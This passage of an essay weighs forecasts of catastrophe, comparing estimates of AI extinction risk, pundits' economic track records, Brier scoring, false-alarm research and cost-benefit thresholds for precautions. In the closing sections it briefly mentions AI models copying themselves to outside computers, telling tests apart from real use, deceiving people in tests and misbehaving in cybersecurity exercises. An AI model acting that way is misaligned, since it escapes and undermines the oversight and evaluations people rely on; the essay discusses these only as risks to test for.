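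An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the second wording on experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, an expert's estimate of 3% is better evidence that the expert is worried than that the risk is 3% rather than 0.3%.

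### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. If someone claimed an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, nobody would act on it without asking for the evidence. They see only three ways to justify a probability: past cases, a reliable model or the forecaster's own judgement. For asteroids we have past cases and a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate how rare large impacts are from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and they can use physics to work out how large an asteroid must be to cause a global disaster. For AI we have only forecasters' judgement, and their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

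Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust her estimate of AI risk. A forecaster who was perfect except that she never put any danger below 1% would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet by their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, using a common scoring rule, that her record was worse than a perfect forecaster's. They conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting AI, since the restrictions would heavily burden people who could reasonably reject the estimates. They prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

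Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, who previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. That claim is the weakest point in their essay, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would raise it.

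Hickman adds that governments have to think about many dangers without a good reference class, such as a war turning nuclear, and that changes in a forecast can be useful even if its level is doubtful. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while some well-known magazines and broadcasters were still publishing articles that said Russia wouldn't. The invasion began on 24 February. This shows that forecasting can work for geopolitics, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. But forecasters of AI extinction have nothing like gathering troops to watch, and they can't find out within weeks who was right.

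She also imagines two people, one who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. The first person sees a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, the first would raise their estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. But the first person's figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of something that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies that the risk is already at least one in 100,000, ten times this person's estimate. The error supports Hickman's argument in a way, because nobody could have spotted it if the two people had just said "negligible" and "serious".

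Karger's advice to test a decision with both the superforecasters' 0.3% and the experts' 3% seems the most practical. If the best policy is the same in both cases, nobody has to choose between the numbers. If it changes, the policy depends on a figure that nobody can justify well, and its proponents should admit that. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they too want policies that work across a range of estimates.

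### An estimate from two anchors

To estimate the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2100, someone could take one starting figure from past inventions and another from the survey of AI researchers, then adjust each for what it leaves out. All the adjustments below are invented, and each multiplies the odds, as in Bayes' rule.

| | Past inventions | AI researchers in 2023 |
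|---|---|---|
| Start | 1%, from a hundred major inventions without such a disaster | 5% |
| Adjustments | × 5, because companies want AI to outdo people at almost everything and can't read its aims | × 1.5 for fast progress since 2023; × 0.7 for no clear power-seeking so far; × 0.7 in case worried researchers were likelier to answer |
| Result | 5% | 4% |
| Result with other defensible adjustments | 2% (× 2) to 17% (× 20) | 2% (× 0.3) to 10% (× 2) |

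The factor of five applies only to the first column. AI researchers already knew in 2023 what makes AI different from other inventions, so applying the factor to their answer would count the same facts twice. The survey question also included no date, so the second column depends on the assumption that nearly all of the risk the researchers had in mind falls before 2100.

The close agreement between 5% and 4% offers little reassurance, because anchoring bias can easily lead someone who has seen the survey figure to choose a factor that brings the first estimate near it. The safest way is to write down the adjustments for one anchor before looking at the other, or to have two people each adjust one anchor. Even then, the bottom row is a fairer statement of the result than the row above it.

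The sums also show how much someone with an extreme view has to prove. To get from 1% to 95%, Yudkowsky and Soares would need arguments and evidence that multiply the odds by about 1,900. A sceptic who goes from the researchers' 5% to one in a million would need arguments and evidence that divide the odds by about 50,000.

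## Weighing the forecaster's record

Someone who can't settle on a starting probability may decide to trust whoever was right last time. After 2008 that meant Peter Schiff and Nouriel Roubini, and after the inflation of 2021 it meant Larry Summers. All three deserved to be taken seriously, but many of their next forecasts were wrong.

### After the correct calls

| Date | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
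|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Roubini | The government will have to close the markets for a week or two | They stayed open |
| January 2009 | Schiff | A weakening dollar, rampant inflation and a recession of several years | The recession ended in June, the dollar rose, and inflation stayed low until 2021 |
| January 2009 | Roubini | Oil will stay below $40 all year | It ended the year just under $80 |
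| January 2009 | Roubini | Advanced economies will be in recession throughout 2009 and 2010, even with perfect policy | The US economy was growing again by mid-2009 |
| March 2009 | Roubini | The S&P 500 will fall below 600 this year | It never fell that far |
| 2012 | Schiff | A worse crash than 2008 is still coming (no date) | It has not come |
| June 2022 | Summers | Ending inflation will take years of high unemployment | Inflation fell to about 3% within a year, with unemployment below 4% |
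| August 2024 | Roubini | No hard landing (a recession caused by high interest rates) | Correct |

The forecasts about oil, shares and market closures come from the journalist Joe Keohane's list of Roubini's mistakes, which *Roubini* quotes. The forecast of a two-year recession comes from a column in the *Telegraph*. Schiff's forecast of a worse crash is the theme of his book *The Real Crash*.

Roubini's housing forecast included a size and a rough date, and he wasn't always gloomy afterwards, though some economists thought he had been right only because he always predicted trouble. In *The Prime of Mr. Nouriel Roubini*, Nariman Behravesh of the forecasting firm IHS Global Insight complained that Roubini had been "singing the doom-and-gloom story for 10 years". But in May 2014 Roubini told a hedge fund conference that many risks had receded. Schiff was on the same panel, and Roubini joked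 that "next to him you should call me Dr. Boom" (Fortune, 2014). When share prices plunged in August 2024, Roubini dismissed fears of a recession and said that markets had predicted far more recessions than had occurred (Fortune, 2024). A forecaster's warnings are more informative if he sometimes says that the risk is low.

Roubini's gloomier forecasts can also be too easy to fulfil. In *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini warns the market is in for a ‘mega-threatened age’*, Pringle (2023) reported Roubini's view that investors would lose trillions. American shares alone were worth more than $40 trillion, so an ordinary fall of 10% would fulfil that forecast.

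Summers made the most instructive mistake in a London speech in June 2022, when he said that containing inflation would take five years of unemployment above 5%, two years at 7.5%, or one year at 10%. In *Can economists get anything right?*, the economist Ethan Harris calls him the prime example of the few prominent economists who expected a true hard landing, and argues that less famous forecasters did well. In the summer of 2023, for instance, the typical Fed policymaker expected unemployment to peak at only 4.5%.

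Summers had blamed inflation largely on an overheated labor market, but Bernanke and Blanchard found that most of it came from energy prices and shortages, which can fade without job losses. His error about the cause hardly mattered in 2021, when he correctly predicted that inflation would rise. It became important only when he had to forecast how inflation would end.

### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

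In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) tested whether people who correctly predict unusual events are good forecasters in general. They used three years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts that economists gave the Wall Street Journal. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast.

The analyst who correctly called the most extreme outcomes, six in all, had the worst record overall. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), an interview with Denrell. The economist Sung Won Sohn was one of the few to foresee a jump in inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous forecasting rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out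 of 55, as Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* recounts.

Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict extreme events, because such events are rare, while people who overreact to a striking piece of evidence often do. Suppose there are 90 careful forecasters and 10 reckless ones, and a crash comes one year in ten. Each reckless forecaster predicts a crash in half of all years, at random. Each careful one has a 5% chance of predicting a crash in a crash year and a 1% chance in any other year. When a crash comes, about five reckless forecasters and four or five careful ones will have predicted it. So about half of the forecasters who become famous for predicting the crash are reckless, although only a tenth of all forecasters are.

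Denrell says that even two correct bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. That is true in this example, where over 90% of the people who called two crashes would be reckless. But if a forecaster called one crash and also predicted no crash in each of nine quiet years, the odds are more than 400 to 1 that she is careful. Her forecasts for the quiet years are much stronger evidence about her than her forecast of the crash.

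The study is limited because it covers three years without a financial crisis, and its definition of extreme would include a forecast of 2.5% inflation when economists expected 2%. Staying close to the average forecast also tends to work in ordinary years but miss recessions. In December 2000, for example, the average forecast for US growth in 2001 was 3.3%, and Baker points out that actual growth was 0.8%. So the finding is a good reason to check the rest of a famous forecaster's record, but not to ignore everyone who disagrees with the consensus.

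### What happens when people check only after disasters

The public usually looks for forecasts that came true rather than checking the years when no crisis came. *It Is Safe to Resume Ignoring the Prophets of Doom ... Right?* (2012) describes how, after the crash, it became popular to search the past for successful apocalyptic predictions.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, used a simulation to show that judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes can badly mislead. They generated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters with the same information. One used it perfectly, and the other always added a large fixed amount to the forecast. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster was off by 0.64 on average and the exaggerator by 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

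In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter because they had not warned the public before an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people. A higher court later acquitted them, but the case gave other scientists a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how a forecaster who exaggerates looks brilliant if a disaster comes, while nobody checks the forecast if none does.

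Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. To judge someone who often gives a 90% chance of a crisis, we should take all the years they gave that chance and count how many had a crisis. If about 90% did, and the forecaster's other probabilities match the results equally well, the forecaster is well calibrated.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then take

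score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The table shows ten years with one crisis.

| Forecast | Score in the crisis year | Score in a quiet year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every year | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 10% every year | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0% every year | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
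| 50% in two boom years, one of which brings the crisis, and 1% in the others | 0.25 | 0.25 in the other boom year, about 0 in the rest | 0.05 |

Over the decade, the forecaster who said 10% does far better than the one who said 90%, though she looks much worse in the crisis year. She is perfectly calibrated, but she gives the same forecast every year, so she can't help anyone decide when to worry. The forecaster in the last row is also well calibrated, and much more useful.

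Summers's 2021 forecast shows why we should compare forecasters' scores on the same question. He gave sustained inflation a one-third chance, which scores 0.44 if we count it as having happened. That is better than the 0.90 someone would have scored by giving it 5%, although it looks poor on its own.

The Brier score has a serious weakness when disasters are rare. If a crisis comes one year in ten, someone who always says there is no danger scores 0.10, almost as good as the 0.09 of someone who forecasts the true risk. If it comes one year in a hundred, the scores are 0.0100 and 0.0099. The score quickly identifies people who predict disaster every year, but it would take an enormous number of forecasts to identify people who are complacent about a rare one.

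A forecasting tournament makes scores easier to compare because everyone answers the same questions, set in advance, but pundits rarely take part in anything like this. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the winner of a large geopolitical tournament beat the simple average of the crowd. The winner trained its forecasters, grouped the best ones into teams and combined their answers with an algorithm.

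In January 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These prophets of economic doom are worried about another collapse* interviewed people famous for foreseeing earlier crashes who now feared an AI bubble. One of them, Dean Baker, had cut back his shares a couple of years before the dot-com crash of 2000 and sold his home in 2004, about two years before house prices fell. He told the newspaper that he was shifting his investments to reduce his exposure to AI, but the article gives no threshold or date for the crash he feared, so nobody could be certain that a later fall in share prices was the one he meant. His record is a reason to take the danger seriously, but his timing has been poor.

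### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Among people who warn about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky has the longest record. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, reviewed part of it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thinks people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probabilities no more weight than those of any other smart person who has studied the subject for a long time. His main examples are these:

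- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers finding some deep insights and building, with little computing power, an AI that could rewrite itself and soon take over the world.

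Garfinkel considers the first two clear failures. The third is still open in principle, but AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. (Hanson had his own miss, because he praised a project called CYC that now looks like a dead end.)

Garfinkel admits that he chose bad predictions on purpose and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He defends the choice partly on the grounds that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. That makes the list a useful corrective for Yudkowsky's admirers, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from it or from Keohane's list of Roubini's mistakes.

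The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected more strongly. He argued that most people with a cleaner record have it because they never made any big claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for someone who opens up a new field. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thinks people should trust him about which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. This seems right, since someone can be the first to notice a danger and still badly misjudge its size.

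Ngo also doubted that exact probabilities matter much for decisions. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave a counterexample. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, preventing the pandemic matters in more than half of futures. Someone dividing money between the two problems needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

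The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad is a fairer test than Garfinkel's list, because Yudkowsky and Christiano chose the question before either knew the answer. Yudkowsky was far too early in 2001, but twenty years later his forecast was closer than that of Christiano, a leading colleague. Neither result is much evidence about whether AIs will want to kill us. The near certainty in his book has to rest on the book's arguments, because his record can't support it.

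### The people who expected fast progress

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, was wasting its time on speculation about AI. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* (2026), he says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He had assumed that mainstream institutions would notice if something so important was coming, and had distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination.

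Matthews cites some successes. He says the predictions that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 were very accurate, and that most of the errors came from underestimating AI companies' revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. When Matthews wrote, spending was on course for $650–700 billion.

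These are impressive forecasts, with numbers and dates. But Matthews picked them after seeing the results, and earlier enthusiasts did worse. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected human-level AI around 2010.

The 2022 tournament avoids this problem because its organisers chose the questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that the two groups assigned to the AI results that happened.

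| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we score these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Both groups would have done much better by saying 50% every time.

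But four surprises in the same direction aren't enough to tell a good forecaster from someone who always expects rapid change. On green technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts were also further off about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Expecting fast change made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which is partly why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. On average, neither group's members beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

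### Does skill at predicting capabilities carry over?

The institute also used the tournament to check whether the people who did best on short-term questions were more or less worried about extinction than the other participants. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed only slightly in accuracy, which left little difference in skill to compare with their beliefs. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. But the evidence does undercut the claims that the best forecasters have shown the danger to be tiny, or that the people who understood AI progress have shown it to be large.

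The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are still a reason to raise their estimate of the risk somewhat. Suppose, for illustration, that a superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction came from a 30% chance that AI will be powerful enough to cause it by 2100 and about a 1.3% chance that such AI would do so. Raising the 30% to 90% gives 1.1%, still well below the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap would have to come from different views about what powerful AI will do, and none of the questions with known answers tested those views.

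People who foresaw fast progress deserve extra trust on the first premise of Carlsmith's argument, that people can build such systems, and perhaps on the second. They deserve little extra trust on whether AIs will seek power or whether people could stop them. Many heads of AI companies also expected fast progress, but they put the danger far lower than Yudkowsky does. To learn who judges the danger better, we would need a record of forecasts about AI's behaviour, such as how often new models will deceive people in tests that nobody has yet run.

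### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Kevin Roose said at a conference in late 2024 that people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. Whether the warnings were false alarms depends on the claim in each one.

| Warning | What it claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction the default outcome | Failed |
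| OpenAI, February 2019 | People might misuse its language model GPT-2, so it would hold back the full version | OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | They didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI will be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Can't fail until 2043 |
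| The Future Society, 2023 | Models trained with at least 10²³ calculations could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned | Companies had already released such models, without a disaster |

Only Yudkowsky's 1999 warning predicted danger by a date that has now passed, and it wasn't about AI. OpenAI was worried about GPT-2 because of things like fake news and spam, though people often cite it as a model that its makers thought could destroy the world. Yudkowsky's widely read 2023 article in Time said that everyone would die *if* someone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. Critics who treat this as a failed prediction about GPT-4 are adding a claim he didn't make.

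A threshold proposed by The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, supports the charge better. It was part of a proposal for regulation, so it wasn't strictly a forecast. But demanding strict rules for a class of models implies that they are dangerous enough to justify the rules, and years of mostly harmless use are evidence that models of that size weren't. The same argument applies, more weakly, to the 2023 open letter. Anyone who proposes such a threshold should say how likely they think a catastrophe is just above it. If their estimate is one in a thousand, a few years without a catastrophe are barely evidence against it.

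The charge of failed forecasts is mostly wrong, because the advocates made few forecasts that could have failed. For the same reason, they have no successful forecasts of catastrophe to point to, and no record that would show whether their probabilities are calibrated. Greg Colbourn's bet is one of the rare forecasts that can be tested, and anyone can check the result at the end of 2027.

### The sceptics' false reassurances

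People who said AI progress would stall have a worse recent record. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. His claim was specific enough to test, and chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

The psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. He could answer that he meant reliability, and that chatbots still make things up. But the "wall" in the title has no measure or date, the same fault as "risk" in the inflation letter. AI models have disproved famous conjectures, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of "wall".

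Sceptics had a much better record earlier. Anyone who told Moravec in 1988, or Yudkowsky in 2001, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2010 was right. A sceptic who had been right for so long could easily mistake a good record in a slow period for an understanding of what was holding AI back.

Bryan Caplan's record is a warning against trusting forecasters outside the subjects where they have succeeded. After winning his inflation bet with Murphy, he bet Matthew Barnett in early 2023 that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his economics exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just gotten a D on one of the exams, but GPT-4 got an A on it that March. Caplan had beaten Murphy largely by looking up the inflation rate implied by bond prices, and he had no such market to consult about AI.

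## Acting on a warning that may be a false alarm

Even a forecaster with a good record can usually give only a probability, so someone still has to decide what to do about a disaster that may never come. Filling sandbags every spring can be right even if the flood comes only one year in ten. Whether a particular measure against a disaster is worth taking is therefore a separate question from how likely the disaster is.

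### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, and a measure that costs C would prevent a share e of that loss. If the disaster has a probability p without the measure, the measure saves p × e × L on average. It is worth taking if that is more than C, which means

p > C ÷ (e × L)

If a flood would do $1 million of damage and $10,000 of sandbags would prevent half of it, the sandbags are worth buying when the chance of a flood is above 2%. The town's 10% chance is well above that.

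In the last part of their study of credit booms, Greenwood and colleagues consider a government that makes banks hold much more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. They assume this would lower output by 1% for two years if no crisis came, and would make a crisis 30% less severe. They put the cost of a crisis at 150% of a year's output, because output usually stays permanently below its earlier trend. The table adds two measures with invented figures, one cheaper and one more expensive.

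| Measure | Cost, in a year's output | Share of the loss prevented | Worth taking if the chance of a crisis is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect fast-lending banks more closely | 0.05% | 3% | 1.1% |
| Make banks hold much more capital | 2% | 30% | 4.4% |
| Raise interest rates enough to cause a recession | 10% | 30% | 22% |

A 37% chance of a crisis within three years, the figure that applied to America's housing boom, would have justified any of these measures. The 7% chance in normal times is too low to justify a deliberate recession. It justifies the capital requirement only if incurring the cost once gives about three years of protection.

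The least certain figure is the share of the loss that a measure prevents. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of it. It can also be close to zero if the warning is wrong about how the loss would happen. Paulson's dialogue with China did almost nothing to protect American banks, so it would not have been a good defence against a banking crisis even if people had been certain one was coming.

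The probability also has to be the one that applies if nobody takes the measure. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. People would probably try to divert it and might well succeed, so the overall chance of extinction could be low, but it would be absurd to cancel the diversion for that reason. The reader thought this makes p(doom) useless, because companies will always do some safety work to make their products reliable, and nobody can say what would happen without any. That is a problem for p(doom), but less of one for a decision about a single extra measure, which requires the chance of catastrophe without that measure if everything else goes on as expected.

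### Catching more crises means more false alarms

A government that wants to act only when a crisis is likely has to choose how strong a warning sign to wait for. Greenwood and colleagues compared several such signs.

| Sign | Crises it preceded | Times a crisis followed within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Debt growth in the top fifth and price growth in the top third, for companies and households at once | 7 of 44 (16%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
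| The same, for either companies or households | 32 of 50 (64%) | 61 of 170 (36%) |
| Debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds, for either | 41 of 50 (82%) | 103 of 515 (20%) |

The sign in the middle row came before 64% of crises. When it appeared, a crisis followed within three years 36% of the time, which is about eight times the threshold for making banks hold more capital. The sign therefore justifies that measure, although someone who judged it by how often it was right would probably dismiss it. Greenwood and colleagues suggest taking mild steps on a loose sign and strong steps only on a strict one. This follows from the formula, because measures that cost less have lower thresholds.

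They also say that a government should impose the capital requirement once the chance of a crisis within three years passes 31%. That figure is how often a crisis follows, on average, when a government uses the best cut-off. The average includes some very strong signs, so a crisis is much less likely after the weakest sign worth acting on. The 31% is therefore compatible with the 4.4% in the first table.

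To justify almost never acting, someone would have to believe that the capital requirement makes a crisis only 2.2% less severe, or that a false alarm costs about 27% of a year's output instead of 2%. Either belief raises the threshold to about 60%, and only the sign in the top row exceeds that. Greenwood and colleagues think such beliefs are almost implausible.

The researchers add that growth was fairly normal after false alarms, which they take as a hint that false alarms do little economic damage. This is weak evidence, because governments weren't acting on these signs, which the researchers defined decades later. Normal growth suggests that a boom without a crisis does little harm, but we can learn little from it about what a government would lose by trying to curb one.

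### What false alarms cost

Acting on the 2010 letter to Bernanke would have meant cancelling $600 billion of bond purchases while unemployment was 9.8% and the Fed had few other ways to help the recovery. Greenwood and colleagues note that unnecessary tightening does more damage when unemployment is high. The Fed also had a less damaging option, which was to buy the bonds, watch for inflation and, if it appeared, raise the interest rate on reserves. Raising the rate could have been painful if people had already come to expect high inflation, but having that option still made cancelling the purchases less valuable as a precaution.

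In the rewritten letter, buying the bonds raised the chance of 5% inflation from 10% to 30%. With those invented figures, cancelling the purchases would have been right only if the harm from lost jobs and output was less than a fifth of the harm from the inflation. That seems unlikely for a year or so of 5% inflation. But if the signatory John Taylor was right that the Fed's policies were holding the recovery back, cancelling would have sacrificed no jobs or output, and would have been worthwhile even if the risk of inflation was small. The dispute was therefore at least as much about whether QE created jobs as about inflation.

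False alarms may also make people ignore the next warning. The best measurements come from tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service issues many warnings and about three-quarters are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004. In an area with a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12–29% more people, other things being equal.

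Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But most of them hadn't noticed the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they didn't notice, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible.

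In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's rate of false alarms did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. The evidence gives some reason to worry that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, but it doesn't show how much harm this does.

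Warnings can lose their effect even when they are accurate. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to see how people reacted to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. At first people moved quickly to safety, but by late summer they reacted much less, even where the alerts were reliable. Reactions faded fastest where people had spent the most time under alert. The researchers attribute the decline to fatigue, and estimate that 8–15% of the civilian casualties in the later months were avoidable if people had kept responding as they did at the start.

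Warnings about AI usually have no equivalent of the all-clear that ends an air-raid alert, so people who take them seriously have to stay worried indefinitely. Advocates could give each warning an end date and, when that date arrives, say publicly whether they are renewing the warning and why.

### When the loss is human extinction

We can also work out the threshold for AI if we put a limit on the loss. The figures that follow are all invented. Suppose we count only the people alive today and value their lives at a total of 100 years of world output, or about $1.5 million each. Suppose also that independent testing of new models costs 0.01% of a year's output, about $12 billion, and prevents 1% of the danger, while a worldwide halt to advanced AI development costs half a year's output, spread over a decade, and prevents half of the danger.

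| Measure | Worth taking above | At the superforecasters' 0.38% | At the AI experts' 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| Worldwide halt | 1% | No | Yes |

The superforecasters and the experts should therefore both support the testing, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of eight. Whether the halt is justified depends on whose estimate is right.

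Some people would put the loss far higher, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born. If L is unlimited, C ÷ (e × L) is zero. A halt would then be worth it even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, and so would any other measure that might help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs whatever a believer gives up.

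One problem with the argument is that it applies to every conceivable cause of extinction, including an alien invasion, and governments can't spend everything on each. The loss is the same for every extinction risk, so a comparison of measures against them depends on how much each measure reduces the probability of extinction for its cost. Even someone who thinks the loss is astronomically large therefore needs good estimates of the probability and of how well the measure works.

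A more serious problem is that measures can backfire. A halt might leave AI development to the least careful groups, or delay an AI that would have helped stop a deadly pandemic. If the loss is enormous, a one-in-a-million chance of making extinction more likely matters as much as a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it, and nobody can estimate either. If the loss is infinite and some risk remains whatever we do, every option has an infinite expected loss, so we can't use the formula to choose between them.

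Most people who worry about AI don't need this argument, though. A 1% chance is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's wager, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust all such estimates, agree that a 1% chance of billions of deaths would have drastic implications for policy.

They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Independent testing might be one, since it could also catch ordinary faults. Such policies avoid the argument about unlimited losses because they would be justified even if L, the possible loss, were modest. But another reader of their essay asked whether policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. For example, testing that removed 1% of a 3% risk would still leave a risk of 2.97%.

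Governments can also choose measures that they can undo. A licensing rule that expires after two years does less harm than a permanent one if the alarm turns out to be false. Similarly, holding back a model is safer than publishing its weights, because a company can always release the model later but can't recall copies people have downloaded. A delay can still do harm, and choosing a reversible measure helps only if someone is willing to reverse it.

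### Measures that wait for a sign

A government or company can also promise a costly measure that takes effect only if AI shows a particular ability. For example, a company could promise that if a model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, the company won't release it until independent testers have failed to make it escape. Several AI companies have published policies of this general kind since 2023.

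The advantage is that people who disagree about the risk today may agree about what to do after a test. Suppose the superforecasters and the experts agree that a test has an 80% chance of a bad result if AI is on course to cause extinction, and an 8% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives their new estimates.

| | Today | After a bad result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 3.7% | 0.08% |
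| AI experts | 3% | 24% | 0.7% |

The halt is worth it if the risk is above 1%, so they disagree about it now but would agree after either test result. No existing test is nearly this informative, partly because models can often distinguish tests from real use. But even a weaker test would bring some people to the same decision.

A warning sign has to appear early enough to act on. On average, the sign in the middle row of the banking table first appeared about three and a half years before a crisis, and the looser sign appeared more than six years before. Nobody knows how much warning there would be before an AI developed a dangerous ability, and a company might train a much more capable model between tests. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level gives more time but causes more false alarms.

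What the threshold measures also matters. The Future Society proposed a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. Observed abilities are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. Anthropic's tests before release, for example, gave no indication of how badly its models would behave in the cybersecurity exercises.

A company that would lose money by stopping also has a reason to decide that its model fell just short of the threshold, so an outside body should run the test. The promise should state exactly which result triggers the restriction, what happens next and what would end the restriction. Someone who thinks the risk is already 3% may still object that waiting for a sign is too dangerous. By the figures above, that objection is correct, so such a promise is a compromise for people who can't agree on a halt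 now.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't come, the forecaster may have been wrong or the action may have worked. The euro crisis is an example. In July 2012 investors feared that the currency would break up, and the interest rate on Spain's ten-year debt reached 7.69%, according to Treasury & Risk's *Citi Sees 90% Chance of Greek Exit* (2012). On 26 July, CNNMoney (2012) reported that Willem Buiter, the chief economist of Citigroup, saw a 90% chance that Greece would leave the euro within 12 to 18 months, up from his previous estimate of 50–75%.

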